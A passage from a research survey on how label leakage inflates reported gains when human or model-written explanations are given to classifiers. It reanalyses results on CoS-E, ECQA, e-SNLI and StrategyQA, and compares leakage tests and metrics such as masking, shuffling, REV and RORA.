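Dhaini, Vladika and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-Generated Textual Explanations Enhance Model Classification Performance?*, also judged explanations by their effect on accuracy. They used 840 examples from e-SNLI and 750 from HealthFC, a dataset in which a model decides whether medical evidence supports a health claim, refutes it or leaves it open. They fine-tuned four BERT-type models and prompted three large language models (GPT-4o mini, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.3). On e-SNLI, human explanations raised average accuracy by about 29 points for the fine-tuned models and 15 for the prompted ones. On HealthFC, they raised it by about 3 points for the fine-tuned models and lowered it by 9 for the prompted ones. The HealthFC explanations may have added little new information, because they summarize evidence the models already had in full.

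Dhaini and colleagues also had language models write explanations, with instructions not to reveal the label or hint at it. On e-SNLI, these explanations raised the accuracy of the fine-tuned models by 8 to 19 points and lowered the accuracy of the prompted models by 7 to 16 points. They conclude that people can write more helpful explanations than language models on some datasets. But the people who wrote the e-SNLI explanations were not told to hide the label, so leakage could account for much of the human explanations' advantage. The comparison does not control for this.

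### Which explanations produce the gain

A direct estimate requires knowing which explanations leak. Sun and colleagues identified these in their audit of CoS-E v1.11 and reported accuracy separately for each of the audit's four groups.

They fine-tuned T5 on all the training questions but attached explanations to a random 5% of them, about 490 questions, and averaged the results over three such selections. The resulting models got 72.53% of the validation questions right when given each question with its own explanation. Plain T5, trained without explanations, got 46.11% right when given the same explanations, a difference of 26.42 points. Each group of questions contributes to this total its own gain multiplied by its share of the questions.

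| Leaks the answer? | Adds background knowledge? | Share of questions | Plain T5 | T5 trained with 5% | Gain in points | Contribution in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 44.80% | 46.80% | 89.03% | 42.23 | 18.92 |
| No | No | 43.65% | 45.97% | 54.72% | 8.75 | 3.82 |
| Yes | Yes | 6.72% | 46.34% | 87.40% | 41.06 | 2.76 |
| No | Yes | 4.83% | 40.68% | 59.89% | 19.21 | 0.93 |
| All explanations | | 100% | 46.11% | 72.53% | 26.42 | 26.42 |

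Leaking explanations account for 21.7 of the 26.4 points, or 82%. Explanations that add knowledge without leaking account for 0.9 points, or 3.5%. The other 14.5% comes from explanations that do neither. These shares hardly depend on the amount of training. For the T5 trained with all the explanations, they are 79% for the leaking ones and just under 5% for those that only add knowledge.

Knowledge contributes very little to the gain, partly because CoS-E contains so little of it. Accuracy did rise by 19 points on questions where the explanation adds knowledge without leaking the answer, but that is less than half the rise with leaking explanations. When an explanation leaks the answer, accuracy rose by 41 points with added knowledge and 42 without it, so the knowledge made no visible difference. Jiang and colleagues saw the same pattern on StrategyQA.

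Accuracy rose by 8.75 points even when the explanations contained nothing useful, such as "This word is most relevant" for a question about why a person would like a large house. This is probably because plain T5 had not been trained with explanations in its input, and the extra text lowered its accuracy. It got 57.00% of all the validation questions right without explanations, 11 points more than with them. The T5 trained with some explanations got 53.78% right when it received none, and 54.72% on the questions with useless ones. It seems to have learned to ignore useless text, so its accuracy on those questions was about what it would have been without any explanations.

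If so, part of the gain in the other groups must also come from getting used to the format. If this effect is worth 8.75 points in every group, it accounts for a third of the total gain. The additional gain from leaking explanations accounts for 65%, and the additional gain from explanations that only add knowledge accounts for 2%.

### The 47% gain

Sun and colleagues draw a more favorable conclusion. According to their abstract, explanations for only 5% of the training data improve performance on CoS-E by 47.22%, after controlling for explanations that leak the answer without adding knowledge. This figure comes from the smallest group, in which explanations add knowledge and don't leak. Accuracy in this group rose from 40.68% to 59.89%, so the 47.22% is a relative gain, equal to about 19 percentage points.

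The group has only 59 questions. Plain T5 got 24 right, and the models trained with some explanations averaged a little over 35, so the headline gain is about 11 questions. The standard error of an accuracy p on n questions is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is about 6.4 points for both results. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 9 points, and the 95% interval for the gain runs from about 1.5 to 37 points. But both models answered the same questions, so the true uncertainty depends on how many individual answers changed, which the paper doesn't report. Accuracy also varied with the choice of training explanations, with a standard deviation of 5.24 points across the three selections in this group.

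The baseline is a bigger problem. Sun and colleagues describe the 40.68% as accuracy "without rationales", but it appears to be plain T5's accuracy when it does receive explanations. The caption of their results table lists this column among those where every model gets explanations at test time. Plain T5's accuracies in the four groups also support this reading. They correspond to 256, 245, 38 and 24 correct answers, or 563 out of 1,221 in total. That is 46.11%, exactly its overall accuracy with CoS-E explanations. Without explanations, it answered 696 questions correctly, or 57.00%.

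The appendix supports this reading. It lists only the question and the options in plain T5's input format. When it evaluates model-written explanations, it subtracts 57.0% as the accuracy without explanations. The 47.22% therefore comes from comparing a model trained with explanations to one that was trained without them and did worse when given them.

A fair comparison would need the accuracy of plain T5 on the 59 questions without explanations, which the paper doesn't give. If that accuracy were 57.00%, as on the whole validation set, the gain would be 2.9 points, or 5% in relative terms, but these questions may be harder or easier than average.

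If we again assume that plain T5 without explanations is equally accurate in all four groups, the overall gain of 15.5 points, from 57.00% to 72.53%, would divide differently. Leaking explanations would contribute 16.4 points, slightly more than the whole gain. Explanations that only add knowledge would contribute 0.1 points, and useless ones would reduce the gain by 1 point. Nobody can check the assumption from the published figures, but leaking explanations account for most of the gain under either baseline.

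Some evidence still suggests that knowledge helped on the 59 questions. Training with more than 5% of the explanations raised accuracy there to between 69% and 74%, at least 12 points above the 57.00%. On the questions with useless explanations, accuracy never rose above 58%. This difference makes it plausible that T5 used the content of the explanations for the 59 questions, though it could have done so in a shallow way, by matching their words to the options.

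The abstract also reports a gain of 57.14% for ECQA. This is again a relative gain, from 54.95% to 86.35%, and the baseline is plain T5 given explanations it never trained on. Against plain T5's 57.00% without explanations, the relative gain would be 51%. More importantly, Sun and colleagues didn't sort the ECQA explanations by whether they leak the label, so this figure includes the leaking ones, which are the large majority. They controlled only for sentence order, by shuffling each explanation.

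Order alone raised accuracy considerably. A T5 trained on 5% of the ECQA explanations in their original order reached 93.94% accuracy when the test explanations also kept that order, but 76.66% when Sun and colleagues shuffled them. After training on all the explanations in their original order, its accuracy was 97.79% with ordered test explanations and 76.33% with shuffled ones. If Yao and colleagues left the order unchanged, that order may account for a large part of their 98.9% accuracy.

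Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their models may still have benefited from leakage in the shuffled explanations, so they turned to QuaRTz.

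## Which tests separate leakage from useful information?

Shuffling the sentences of an ECQA explanation hides which option came first, but the wrong options still have a "not" beside them. The other tests for leakage have similar gaps. Most change the text a model receives and compare its accuracy before and after, so the result also depends on anything else the change affects.

### Removing the question

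In an explanation-only test on multiple-choice questions, the model should still get the answer options. If it scores well above chance, the explanations contain enough information to identify many of the answers without doing the task.

The right baseline for accuracy is the share of the most common label, since always guessing that label achieves it. *Judging by the Cover* (2026), an audit of datasets for testing the truthfulness of language models, includes two datasets on which a simple classifier had high accuracy mainly because one label was so common. The audit therefore relies on AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random example of one label above a random example of the other. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, whatever the mix of labels. The classifier received only six surface features of each text, including its word count. On MedHallu, which pairs correct medical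 conclusions with false ones written by a model, it reached an AUC of 0.821, compared with 0.710 using word count alone. A classifier like this takes almost no compute and can find leaks that don't involve a word naming the label.

The explanation-only test also produces false alarms. It would flag the basketball explanation because only one option mentions air. It can also miss leaks if the model is too weak or has never trained on explanations. On CoS-E, people found far fewer answers from the explanations alone than a fine-tuned BERT did. A low score is reassuring only if it comes from a strong model fine-tuned on such input.

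Even a high score from the explanation alone shows only that the answer is available there. A researcher has to change the explanation to find out whether a model takes the answer from it when the model also has the question.

### Masking the label words

If an explanation states the answer, a researcher can delete it or replace it with a neutral token, but it isn't always easy to find. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026), which studies what happens when one model receives another's reasoning, looks for the point where that reasoning reveals the answer. In competition mathematics, where every answer is an integer, searching for the number was enough. In multiple-choice questions and logic puzzles, the answer could be paraphrased, so a second language model had to judge whether it had appeared.

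*Multi-Legal-Bench* (Ovcharov, 2026) provides an instructive recent case of masking. It tested nine language models on court decisions from public registries in five countries. The models predicted facts that the registries record about each decision, such as the type of court or the form of the document. These texts were not written as explanations, but like explanations, they come from someone who already knew the label, and they often state it. For example, a Polish judgment has the heading "wyrok", which is also its label.

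Ovcharov first ran a scan that uses no model. It searches the first 1,500 characters of each document for label names and picks the longest one it finds, or the most common label if it finds none. On one Dutch task, telling a court's ruling from an advisory opinion, the scan was right 96% of the time. Ovcharov then masked the label names and their inflected forms, 6 to 10 per document on average, and ran the scan and the models again. The table shows the six tasks on which the scan had beaten always guessing the most common label.

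| Task | Scan before masking | Scan after masking | Median change for nine models, in points | Largest drop | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch document form | 96.5% | 51.2% | −15.6 | −47.5 | −0.1 |
| French court type | 83.9% | 33.2% | −1.1 | −6.7 | 0.0 |
| Polish document form | 66.5% | 33.2% | −8.3 | −11.6 | −0.8 |
| Czech document form | 56.3% | 45.8% | −15.5 | −26.0 | −4.2 |
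| Lithuanian court type | 48.8% | 25.1% | −14.8 | −27.2 | +0.9 |
| French document form | 45.0% | 16.9% | −13.9 | −30.1 | −0.8 |

Eight of the nine models lost accuracy significantly on at least four of the six tasks. On the Dutch task, Qwen3 32B fell from 99.8% to 52.3%, close to the 50% expected from guessing between two equally common labels. Claude Sonnet 5 went from 100% to 99.9% on the same documents. Before masking, all nine models had scored above 99% on this task, so the leak had also hidden a large difference between them.

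The scan's score would have been a poor guide to which results depend on the names. The scan found 84% of the French court types, yet masking the names lowered the median model's score there by only about a point. On the Polish task, masking lowered the scan's score to 33%, while the models still scored between 57% and 71%. An earlier version of the paper had concluded that the models were looking up the names on this task, where most had scored only a few points above the scan before masking.

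Masking leaves other clues in the text, so accuracy after masking still does not measure reasoning. In the Dutch task, every advisory opinion comes from the office of the Procurator General, and the masked documents still name that office. According to Ovcharov, the models that kept their accuracy use that name to find the answer. Sonnet may therefore have reached 99.9% only by looking for the office's name instead of the label's. Ovcharov treats accuracy after masking as an upper bound on what a task measures beyond finding the label's name.

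A drop in score after masking can also have causes other than the missing answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 18.7 points on the Lithuanian task, partly because it more often replied with a paragraph instead of a single word, and the scoring program used only the first line. The mask itself can also lower the accuracy of a model that has never trained with it. When Carton and colleagues replaced each word outside the highlights with a mask token, the accuracy of a BERT model without this training fell on all three of their datasets. When they deleted the words instead, its accuracy rose on MultiRC and stayed about the same on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. The two methods gave nearly identical results once BERT had trained on such texts.

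Training on masked text has its own drawback, since a model can learn to infer what the masks hide. In English, "not" follows an auxiliary verb. Jiang and colleagues point out that a masked word before the main verb, combined with a mismatch in tense, probably hides a negation. Their models used such clues in pilot experiments.

The words that remain after masking may also be enough to identify the label. *READER* (2026) presents a system that judges whether a person or an AI wrote a text and explains its verdict. A classifier that received only the explanation recovered the verdict 99.97% of the time, and 99.82% after the researchers masked the words for "AI" and "human". This is not a problem for READER, because its explanations are supposed to match its verdicts. If the explanations were a model's input, the same figures would mean that masking had removed almost none of the leakage.

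### Shuffling the sentences

Shuffling changes the order of an explanation's sentences but keeps every word. Sun and colleagues used it on ECQA, where annotators had always discussed the correct option first. They fine-tuned T5 on either original or shuffled explanations and tested each model on both.

| Training questions with an explanation | Trained on original order, tested on original | Trained on original order, tested on shuffled | Trained on shuffled, tested on original | Trained on shuffled, tested on shuffled |
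|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 93.94% | 76.66% | 86.65% | 86.35% |
| 10% | 96.56% | 73.46% | 92.55% | 93.01% |
| 20% | 97.21% | 70.02% | 95.41% | 94.70% |
| 30% | 97.46% | 66.91% | 95.85% | 95.52% |
| 100% | 97.79% | 76.33% | 97.30% | 96.56% |

With explanations for 5% of the training questions, the model trained on the original order lost 17 points on shuffled text. With explanations for 30%, it lost more than 30 points, so the additional examples had mostly taught it to rely on the order. The models trained on shuffled text did about equally well on shuffled and original text, so shuffled text isn't harder to use in itself.

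A drop in accuracy after shuffling shows how much one model relies on order, not how much the explanations leak. A model that uses a different leak will pass the test. T5 trained on shuffled explanations couldn't rely on their order, but it still reached 96.56% once all the training questions had explanations. It may have used the knowledge in the explanations, or it may have picked the option without a "not". The test also doesn't suit CoS-E, because a typical explanation there is a single short sentence, which leaves nothing to shuffle.

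### Replacing the explanation

Another test gives the model an explanation that doesn't belong to the example. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) includes this baseline and finds that both human-written and machine-written explanations lead to higher accuracy at test time than random ones. It concludes that explanations must be informative and high-quality.

Random explanations are a good control for the effect of extra text. If accuracy rises even with them, the model has probably just adapted to the format. They don't separate leakage from useful information well, because an explanation that reveals the right answer will also beat a random one. The comparison may even exaggerate the benefit of leaking explanations. A model that has learned to copy answers will copy a wrong one from an explanation written for another example, and its accuracy can then fall below the baseline without explanations.

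A more useful test for leakage replaces the explanation with text that gives the answer but not the reasons. Jiang and colleagues wrote two such texts for every question. One gives only the answer, as in "The answer is Rio de Janeiro." The other combines the question and answer into a statement, such as "Rio de Janeiro is known for disco." They trained T5 with each kind of text and measured how much it improved accuracy over a model that received only the question.

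On ECQA, the human explanations raised accuracy by 42.5 points, the restatements by 40.2 and the bare answers by 43.2. The human explanations were much longer but helped no more than a sentence that names the answer. T5 may have used the rest of the explanation, but its accuracy provides no evidence that it did. On StrategyQA, where the human text is a list of relevant facts, the facts raised accuracy by 13.8 points and the bare answers by 40.6.

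Chan, Nie and colleagues (2022), in *FRAME*, studied scores that rate an explanation by how much it helps a second model predict the label that the explanation is meant to support. Nothing is more consistent with a label than the label itself, so they require a good score to give its highest value to the bare label. That requirement is sensible for a measure of consistency, but any score that meets it rewards leakage. They also found that existing scores often fail to meet it. The second model has its own knowledge from pretraining, which makes the explanation's contribution hard to isolate.

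### Scoring leaking explanations separately

A researcher can also leave the explanations unchanged, sort them by whether they leak, and report accuracy for each group. Sun and colleagues traced most of the CoS-E gain to leaking explanations this way. The result depends on the sorting, which is laborious by hand and introduces errors when automated.

*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) combines the two approaches. It measures how much a model benefits from another model's unfinished reasoning, which may already contain the answer. The researchers detected leaks with fixed rules in mathematics and with a language model in science and law-school admission questions. They checked these detectors against 205 hand-labeled sentences, then recalculated the benefit without the cases where the answer had already appeared.

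Sorting explanations with an explanation-only model creates a bias. Lucky guesses put some non-leaking explanations in the leaking group. The other group contains only examples the model got wrong, so misleading explanations are overrepresented there. Accuracy in that group can therefore understate how much an ordinary non-leaking explanation would help.

The non-leaking group may also be tiny. If 97% of e-SNLI explanations leak, only about 300 of the 9,824 test pairs remain. Leakage-adjusted simulatability, a score for explanations of a model's own outputs, weights both groups equally so that the larger one doesn't dominate, but it is undefined when every explanation leaks. Jiang and colleagues had this problem on StrategyQA with the bare answers.

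The groups can also differ in difficulty, since workers may have given away the answer more often on easy questions. Each group's accuracy with explanations therefore needs to be compared with its accuracy without them. The second figure is missing for the CoS-E result of 47%.

### REV

*REV* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2022) tries to remove the effect of leakage from an explanation's score. It measures how much the explanation helps a model predict the label compared with a "vacuous rationale", which only restates the question and answer. For a question about where mushrooms stay fresh, the vacuous rationale is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." An explanation that only repeats this should score about zero.

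The score uses conditional V-information, a version of the added information I(E; Y | X) from the coin example. The ordinary definition assumes a perfect reader. An explanation in a language that a model can't read would count as fully informative, although the model could do nothing with it. V-information counts only what the models in a chosen family V can use, for example every model that fine-tuning T5 could produce. Write B for the restatement. The uncertainty that remains for this family is

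H_V(Y | B) = the lowest average of −log p(y | b) that any model in V can achieve,

where p(y | b) is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. The conditional V-information of the explanation is the amount by which this uncertainty falls when the model also gets the explanation:

I_V(E → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | E, B).

To estimate it, Chen and colleagues fine-tune two T5 models on human explanations and gold labels. One model, g′, gets only the restatement b, and the other, g, gets the explanation as well. The score for one example is

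REV = log g(y | e, b) − log g′(y | b).

If g′ gives the label a probability of 0.5 and g gives it 0.8, REV is log(0.8/0.5), or about 0.47 with natural logarithms. A negative score means the explanation made the label less probable.

Human explanations averaged 1.39 on QuaRTz, 0.79 on ECQA, 0.24 on CoS-E and 0.08 on e-SNLI. This order fits the evidence that ECQA explanations contain much more knowledge than those in CoS-E. Chen and colleagues also tried sentences that contain the answer but are irrelevant to the question, such as "Bark is covering" for a question about how dogs communicate, where the answer is "bark". These sentences averaged 0.26 for 250 answers, compared with 1.14 for the human explanations, so naming the answer was not enough for a high score.

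The method depends on the restatement leaving some doubt about the label. If b already reveals y, then H_V(Y | B) is close to zero and no explanation can reduce it much further. Jiang and colleagues raise this objection, which affects how to interpret the e-SNLI result. The restatement in e-SNLI says, in slightly varied wording, that the premise implies, contradicts or is unrelated to the hypothesis, which almost states the label. Chen and colleagues attribute the low score to formulaic explanations, but it could equally be low because even good explanations had nothing left to add.

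Another weakness of REV is that its two T5 models receive only the restatement, not the question. An explanation can therefore raise the score by supplying information missing from the restatement, even if it explains nothing. When Jiang and colleagues used the question as its own explanation, REV was 0.436, higher than for any of the human explanations they tested. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the score ignores whether an explanation is true and can reward a convincing argument for a wrong label.

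### RORA

Jiang and colleagues designed RORA to measure only what the part of an explanation that doesn't leak adds to the question. With L for the leaking part of E, this is

I_V(E without L → Y | X).

They train a model to disregard L instead of trying to cut it out of the text. For example, the gold label for the StrategyQA question of whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse is "True", and the explanation lists facts about people and horses and ends with "The answer is True."

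1. A small model learns to predict the label from the explanation alone. For StrategyQA this is FastText, a very simple text classifier. Jiang and colleagues prefer a small model because it is unlikely to learn any reasoning and will tend to rely on shortcuts.
2. Integrated gradients, an attribution method, estimates how much each word contributed to the small model's predictions. The researchers average these values over the whole dataset and flag every word above a threshold. In the example, "True" in the last sentence should be flagged.
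3. A T5 model fills in the flagged words again, once for each possible label. It gets the label, the question and the rest of the explanation. One version of the example now ends with "The answer is True" and another with "The answer is False", but the gold label stays "True" in both. If a flagged word follows from the question and not from the label, T5 will probably put the same word back, so flagging too many words does little damage.
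4. An evaluator learns to predict the gold label from the question and the explanation, using all the versions together. Because "True" and "False" now appear equally often with each gold label, they no longer help.
5. A baseline model learns to predict the label from the question alone. The RORA score is the average difference between the two models on the original test explanations.

The training in step 4 includes a penalty from a method called invariant risk minimization. With Φ for the evaluator and L_v(Φ) for its prediction error on version v of the data, training minimizes

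Σ_v [ L_v(Φ) + λ · ‖∇_w L_v(w · Φ)‖² ], with the gradient taken at w = 1.

The number w multiplies the evaluator's output. If a slight change in w would reduce the error on one version, the gradient is large and so is the penalty. This pushes the evaluator toward predictions that can't be improved for any single version by rescaling them. The constant λ sets the weight of the penalty, and Jiang and colleagues use 10. With Θ for the baseline model, the final score is the test-set average of

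log p_Φ(y | x, e) − log p_Θ(y | x).

Jiang and colleagues show that a simpler method, training the evaluator on both the original and a masked version of each explanation, fails even with the penalty. The evaluator can detect the mask, so it can use the answer when it is present and reason only when it is masked.

Scores on human explanations were compared with scores on texts that leak the label by design. The accuracy gains are in percentage points, and only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

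| Text given with the question | StrategyQA accuracy gain | StrategyQA REV | StrategyQA RORA | ECQA accuracy gain | ECQA REV | ECQA RORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human explanation | 13.8 | −0.038 | 0.115 | 42.5 | 0.284 | 1.30 |
| Human explanation and bare answer | 40.6 | 0.145 | 0.119 | 43.2 | 0.271 | 1.33 |
| Restatement | 37.6 | −0.005 | 0.043 | 40.2 | 0.013 | 0.325 |
| Bare answer | 40.6 | 0.147 | 0.038 | 43.2 | −0.010 | 0.025 |

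Of the three, only RORA works as it should on both datasets. Adding the bare answer to a human explanation hardly changes its RORA score, and texts without reasons score far lower. REV does about as well on ECQA but gives its highest StrategyQA scores to texts with a bare answer, a failure one would expect when there are only two possible labels.

CoS-E explanations score 0.398 on RORA, not much more than the 0.325 for a restatement. ECQA explanations score 1.30, which suggests that they contain usable knowledge, even though accuracy alone couldn't distinguish them from bare answers. Part of that score may still be leakage, because RORA flags words but not sentence order. The ECQA example that Jiang and colleagues print discusses the correct option first, so their evaluator may have been able to use the order.

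RORA's scores also depend on its settings. In one variant, restatements scored close to zero only after the researchers lowered the threshold for flagging words from 0.1 to 0.01. Values of λ above 100 pushed the scores of good explanations toward zero as well. Anyone using RORA on a new dataset should therefore include some texts with known leaks to check the settings. RORA may also discard legitimate knowledge, because a small model could flag "air" in the basketball explanation for the same reason it flags "True".

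Human ratings partly support RORA. Workers rated how much new information was in explanations that four language models wrote for 229 StrategyQA questions. The correlation with individual ratings was 0.36 for RORA and 0.05 for REV. RORA matches human ratings much better than REV does, but it is still a rough guide to any single explanation.

### A minimal set of controls

A paper that claims a benefit from explanation inputs should report at least the following, using the same test questions throughout.

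1. The accuracy of the plain baseline without explanations, next to that of the model trained and tested with them. A baseline that receives explanations only at test time is not a substitute.
2. The accuracy of a model fine-tuned on the explanations alone, with the answer options if there are any. The share of the most common label and a simple search for label names belong next to it, since both are almost free.
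3. The accuracy after retraining with bare answers, and after retraining with explanations from other examples. The bare answers show how large a gain leakage could produce by itself, and the unrelated explanations show how much comes from having extra text.
4. The accuracy after removing the known clues, such as label names and sentence order, and retraining on the result. The explanation-only test should be repeated on the cleaned text. Ovcharov recommends testing several models, because one that does well without the names can hide how much the others need them.
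5. Separate accuracies for explanations that leak and those that don't, with the number of examples in each group and the plain baseline's accuracy on it.

RORA would also help compare sets of explanations, but it requires several extra models and some tuning. The most convincing result would be a clear gain over the plain baseline on a dataset where a model given only the explanations does no better than guessing.

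## What happens when no human explanation is available at test time?

A model fine-tuned on questions with explanations learns to estimate p(y | x, e), but at test time it usually has to predict y from x alone. If the training explanations leaked the label, the model mostly learned to find the answer in the explanation, which it no longer receives.

### Less practice at the task

Fine-tuning corrects a model in proportion to its error. If the model gives the correct option a probability of p, the training loss is −log p, and the correction to that option's score is proportional to 1 − p. With only the reception question as input, the model might give "people" a probability of 0.4, so 1 − p is 0.6. With the CoS-E explanation added, the probability might be 0.98, which makes the correction thirty times smaller. The model then learns almost nothing more from this question, even if it still couldn't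 answer it without the explanation.

Sun and colleagues tested T5 without explanations after attaching them to different shares of its training questions.

| Training questions with an explanation | CoS-E | ECQA, shuffled | ECQA, original order |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain baseline) | 57.00% | 57.00% | 57.00% |
| 5% | 53.78% | 54.05% | 55.45% |
| 10% | 54.44% | 54.05% | 55.36% |
| 20% | 53.62% | 53.29% | 54.55% |
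| 30% | 53.12% | 52.85% | 53.64% |
| 100% | 48.24% | 38.08% | 31.44% |

When T5 was trained with explanations for up to 30% of the questions, its accuracy without them at test time fell by 1.5 to 4 points. It was still trained to answer from the question alone, because at least 70% of the questions had no explanation. When every training question had an explanation, accuracy fell by 9 points on CoS-E and by up to 26 on ECQA, where guessing would yield 20%.

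Part of this loss may come from the unfamiliar format, because the T5 models were trained with an explanation for every question. But the format was equally unfamiliar in both ECQA columns, and the explanations contained the same sentences. The loss was still almost 7 points larger with the original order, which always puts the correct option first, than with the shuffled order. This suggests that a model learns less from the question when the explanation gives an easier clue, though each figure comes from a single training run.

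The learning curves of Yao and colleagues show the same reliance. When they trained T5 with ECQA explanations and tested it without them, its accuracy fell from 39.3% after training on a tenth of the data to 36.0% after training on all of it, while the plain baseline rose from 47.8% to 56.6%. After the first tenth, T5 could already answer nearly every question when given its explanation, so it had little left to learn from the rest of the data. On CoS-E v1.0, where explanations leak less reliably, accuracy without them rose from 59.4% to 63.4%, but the plain baseline rose more, from 57.2% to 67.9%. The model trained with CoS-E explanations was therefore slightly ahead with the smallest training set, even when tested without them, but it lost this advantage once the training set doubled.

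A model can also come to rely on explanations that don't leak the answer. On QuaRTz, whose explanatory sentences don't contain the answer, plain T5 scored 70.88%. The T5 that Sun and colleagues trained with a sentence for every question scored 64.67% when tested without one, presumably because it had learned to use the stated fact. A drop in accuracy therefore shows that a model relies on its explanations, but not whether they gave away the answer or helped the model work it out.

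The mismatch also hurts models trained on very little data. *FLamE* (Zhou, Zhang and Tan, 2023) used 16 training examples per label from e-SNLI and from e-HANS, a two-label inference dataset whose sentences and explanations follow templates. One of its classifiers was PET, which turns classification into filling in a blank. Training PET with human explanations and testing it without them lowered its accuracy from 78.3% to 60.5% on e-SNLI. On e-HANS, accuracy fell from 70.7% to 47.4%, which is no better than guessing.

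Rajani and colleagues found small gains instead. BERT trained with CoS-E explanations and tested without them scored 65.5% on the v1.0 validation set, compared with 63.8% for the plain baseline. On the v1.11 test set, it scored 58.2% compared with 56.7%. The first gain is about 16 questions out of 950, which could easily be chance variation between two training runs. Rajani and colleagues also report an improvement of about 6% over the best earlier result on the v1.0 test set, but the earlier result came from a different model, GPT, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the explanations.

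The gains appear on both versions, so they may be real. It isn't clear why BERT gained 1.5 points from v1.11 explanations when T5 lost almost 9. The choice of model doesn't obviously explain the difference, because RoBERTa, which is closely related to BERT, also lost about 10 points in Zhou and colleagues' experiments. Explanations used only in training may help a little under some conditions, but in these studies the losses were larger and more frequent than the gains.

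### Explanations written by a model

To avoid the mismatch, a system can retrieve an explanation that someone wrote for another question, or have a model write a new one. A written explanation can't leak the gold label of a test question if the model that writes it sees only the question. For the same reason, it can't add any information about the label in the strict sense. With Ê for the generated explanation,

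I(Ê; Y | X) = 0,

because once the question is known, the text tells an ideal reader nothing more about the answer. It can still help an actual classifier, which may not know everything that the generator learned in pretraining.

Rajani and colleagues named their version CAGE. Its generator, GPT, was given each question and its options, followed by the words "commonsense says", and continued the text. On v1.0, adding the generated text raised BERT's validation accuracy from 63.8% to 72.6%. The text contained one of the options 43% of the time, and BERT chose that option in only about a fifth of those cases. Rajani and colleagues conclude that CAGE does more than point to an answer. The count misses paraphrases, but the gain of almost 9 points without access to the label is the best result for generated explanations in this group of studies.

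The gain from CAGE did not carry over to the five-option version, v1.11, where BERT scored 55.7% with CAGE and 56.7% without it. In many of BERT's errors, the generated explanation contained the right answer. For a question about where to store spare linens near your socks, GPT wrote "dresser drawer is the only place that you can store linens", and BERT still chose another option. Rajani and colleagues suggest directing the classifier's attention to the explanation more explicitly. That would help only when the explanation is right, and a classifier that always followed it would also copy the generator's mistakes. Explanations from the same generator lowered accuracy slightly on two other datasets, by 0.6 points on SWAG and 0.3 on Story Cloze.

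Sun and colleagues trained T5 to write the explanations and got worse results. With generated explanations at test time, most of their classifiers scored between 44% and 47%, and a few scored as low as 36%, compared with 57.00% for plain T5. One question asks where adults use glue sticks, and the correct option is "office". The generator trained on CoS-E produced "glue sticks are used at school", which points to the wrong option "at school". A classifier that relies on this explanation will get the question wrong even if it could have answered correctly without it.

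The classifiers probably trusted such text because of how their training explanations were made. Sun and colleagues had the generator write explanations for the same training questions on which it had learned from human ones. It may have partly memorized the human explanations, in which case its training explanations would have revealed the right answer much more often than its test explanations. The results with human explanations at test time fit this account. Classifiers trained only on generated explanations reached 76.74% accuracy with human ones from CoS-E and 93.37% with those from ECQA, so they must have learned during training that the explanation is a good guide to the answer.

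### Choosing a label before explaining it

Camburu and colleagues split prediction on e-SNLI into two steps, an approach they call explain-then-predict. One network wrote an explanation from the two sentences, and another predicted the label from that explanation alone. They report 81.59% accuracy for a basic version and 81.71% for one with attention, a mechanism that lets the network focus on particular words of the input. A network that predicted the label directly scored 84.01%.

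Errors by the second network probably caused little of the loss, because it predicted the correct label from human explanations 96.83% of the time. If it is equally accurate at identifying the label that a generated explanation supports, the first network must have produced explanations supporting the gold label about 84% of the time to give a final accuracy of 81.71%. Direct prediction is also about 84% accurate, so generating the explanation first doesn't seem to have made the label easier to predict.

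The second network could evidently recover the right label from explanations with missing or wrong reasons. Camburu and colleagues graded explanations for the first 100 test pairs, counting only pairs with the right predicted label and giving partial credit for incomplete reasons. Explanations from the version with attention scored 64.27%.

Wiegreffe and colleagues repeated the two-step method with T5 and also tested the generated explanations together with the original input. The last column below is calculated from the differences they report.

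| Dataset | Plain T5 | Generated explanation alone | Input and generated explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 90.95% | 89.11% | 89.32% |
| CoS-E v1.0 | 69.16% | 53.47% | 57.05% |
| CoS-E v1.11 | 61.75% | 45.45% | 48.98% |

On CoS-E, giving the question back to the classifier recovered only about 4 of the 16 points lost. Wiegreffe and colleagues argue that a generator has to implicitly predict a label before it can explain one, and that it does this badly without training to predict labels. When they trained one T5 to produce both a label and an explanation, using its explanations lowered performance on CoS-E by only about 6 points, instead of 12 or 13.

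The implicit choice follows from how people wrote the training explanations. Each writer had a label to justify, so the explanations for a given input follow the distribution

p(e | x) = Σ_y p(y | x) · p(e | x, y).

A generator that imitates this distribution must choose a label y, usually within the first few words. In e-SNLI, an explanation that it starts with "Just because" will almost certainly support the neutral label. If the generator chose the wrong label, the wording passes that error to the classifier as if it were a reason.

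Randomly sampling explanations makes this worse. Suppose there are two labels, and for every input one is correct with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. A direct classifier picks the more probable label and is right 70% of the time. A generator that samples its explanations supports the more probable label only 70% of the time, so it supports the correct label with probability 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%. Favoring the most probable wording can avoid this loss, but the explanation still conveys only the generator's best prediction of the label.

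### Label cues in GPT-3's explanations

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 to write a separate explanation supporting each label, including the wrong ones, so that the generator did not have to commit to one label. RoBERTa then scored each label with each explanation, and the system chose the label with the highest score across all explanations. With the largest GPT-3, accuracy on e-SNLI was 84.3%, compared with 78.6% for the best baseline. When GPT-3 wrote only one explanation without being given a label, accuracy was 73.3%, below that baseline.

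Most of the explanations were not valid arguments. The researchers checked the explanations for 20 e-SNLI examples and found that only 45% of those written for the gold label logically supported it, but 95% used wording typical of that label, such as "implies" for entailment. In e-HANS, the human explanations for neutral pairs always contain "not know", and GPT-3 had learned to use this phrase too.

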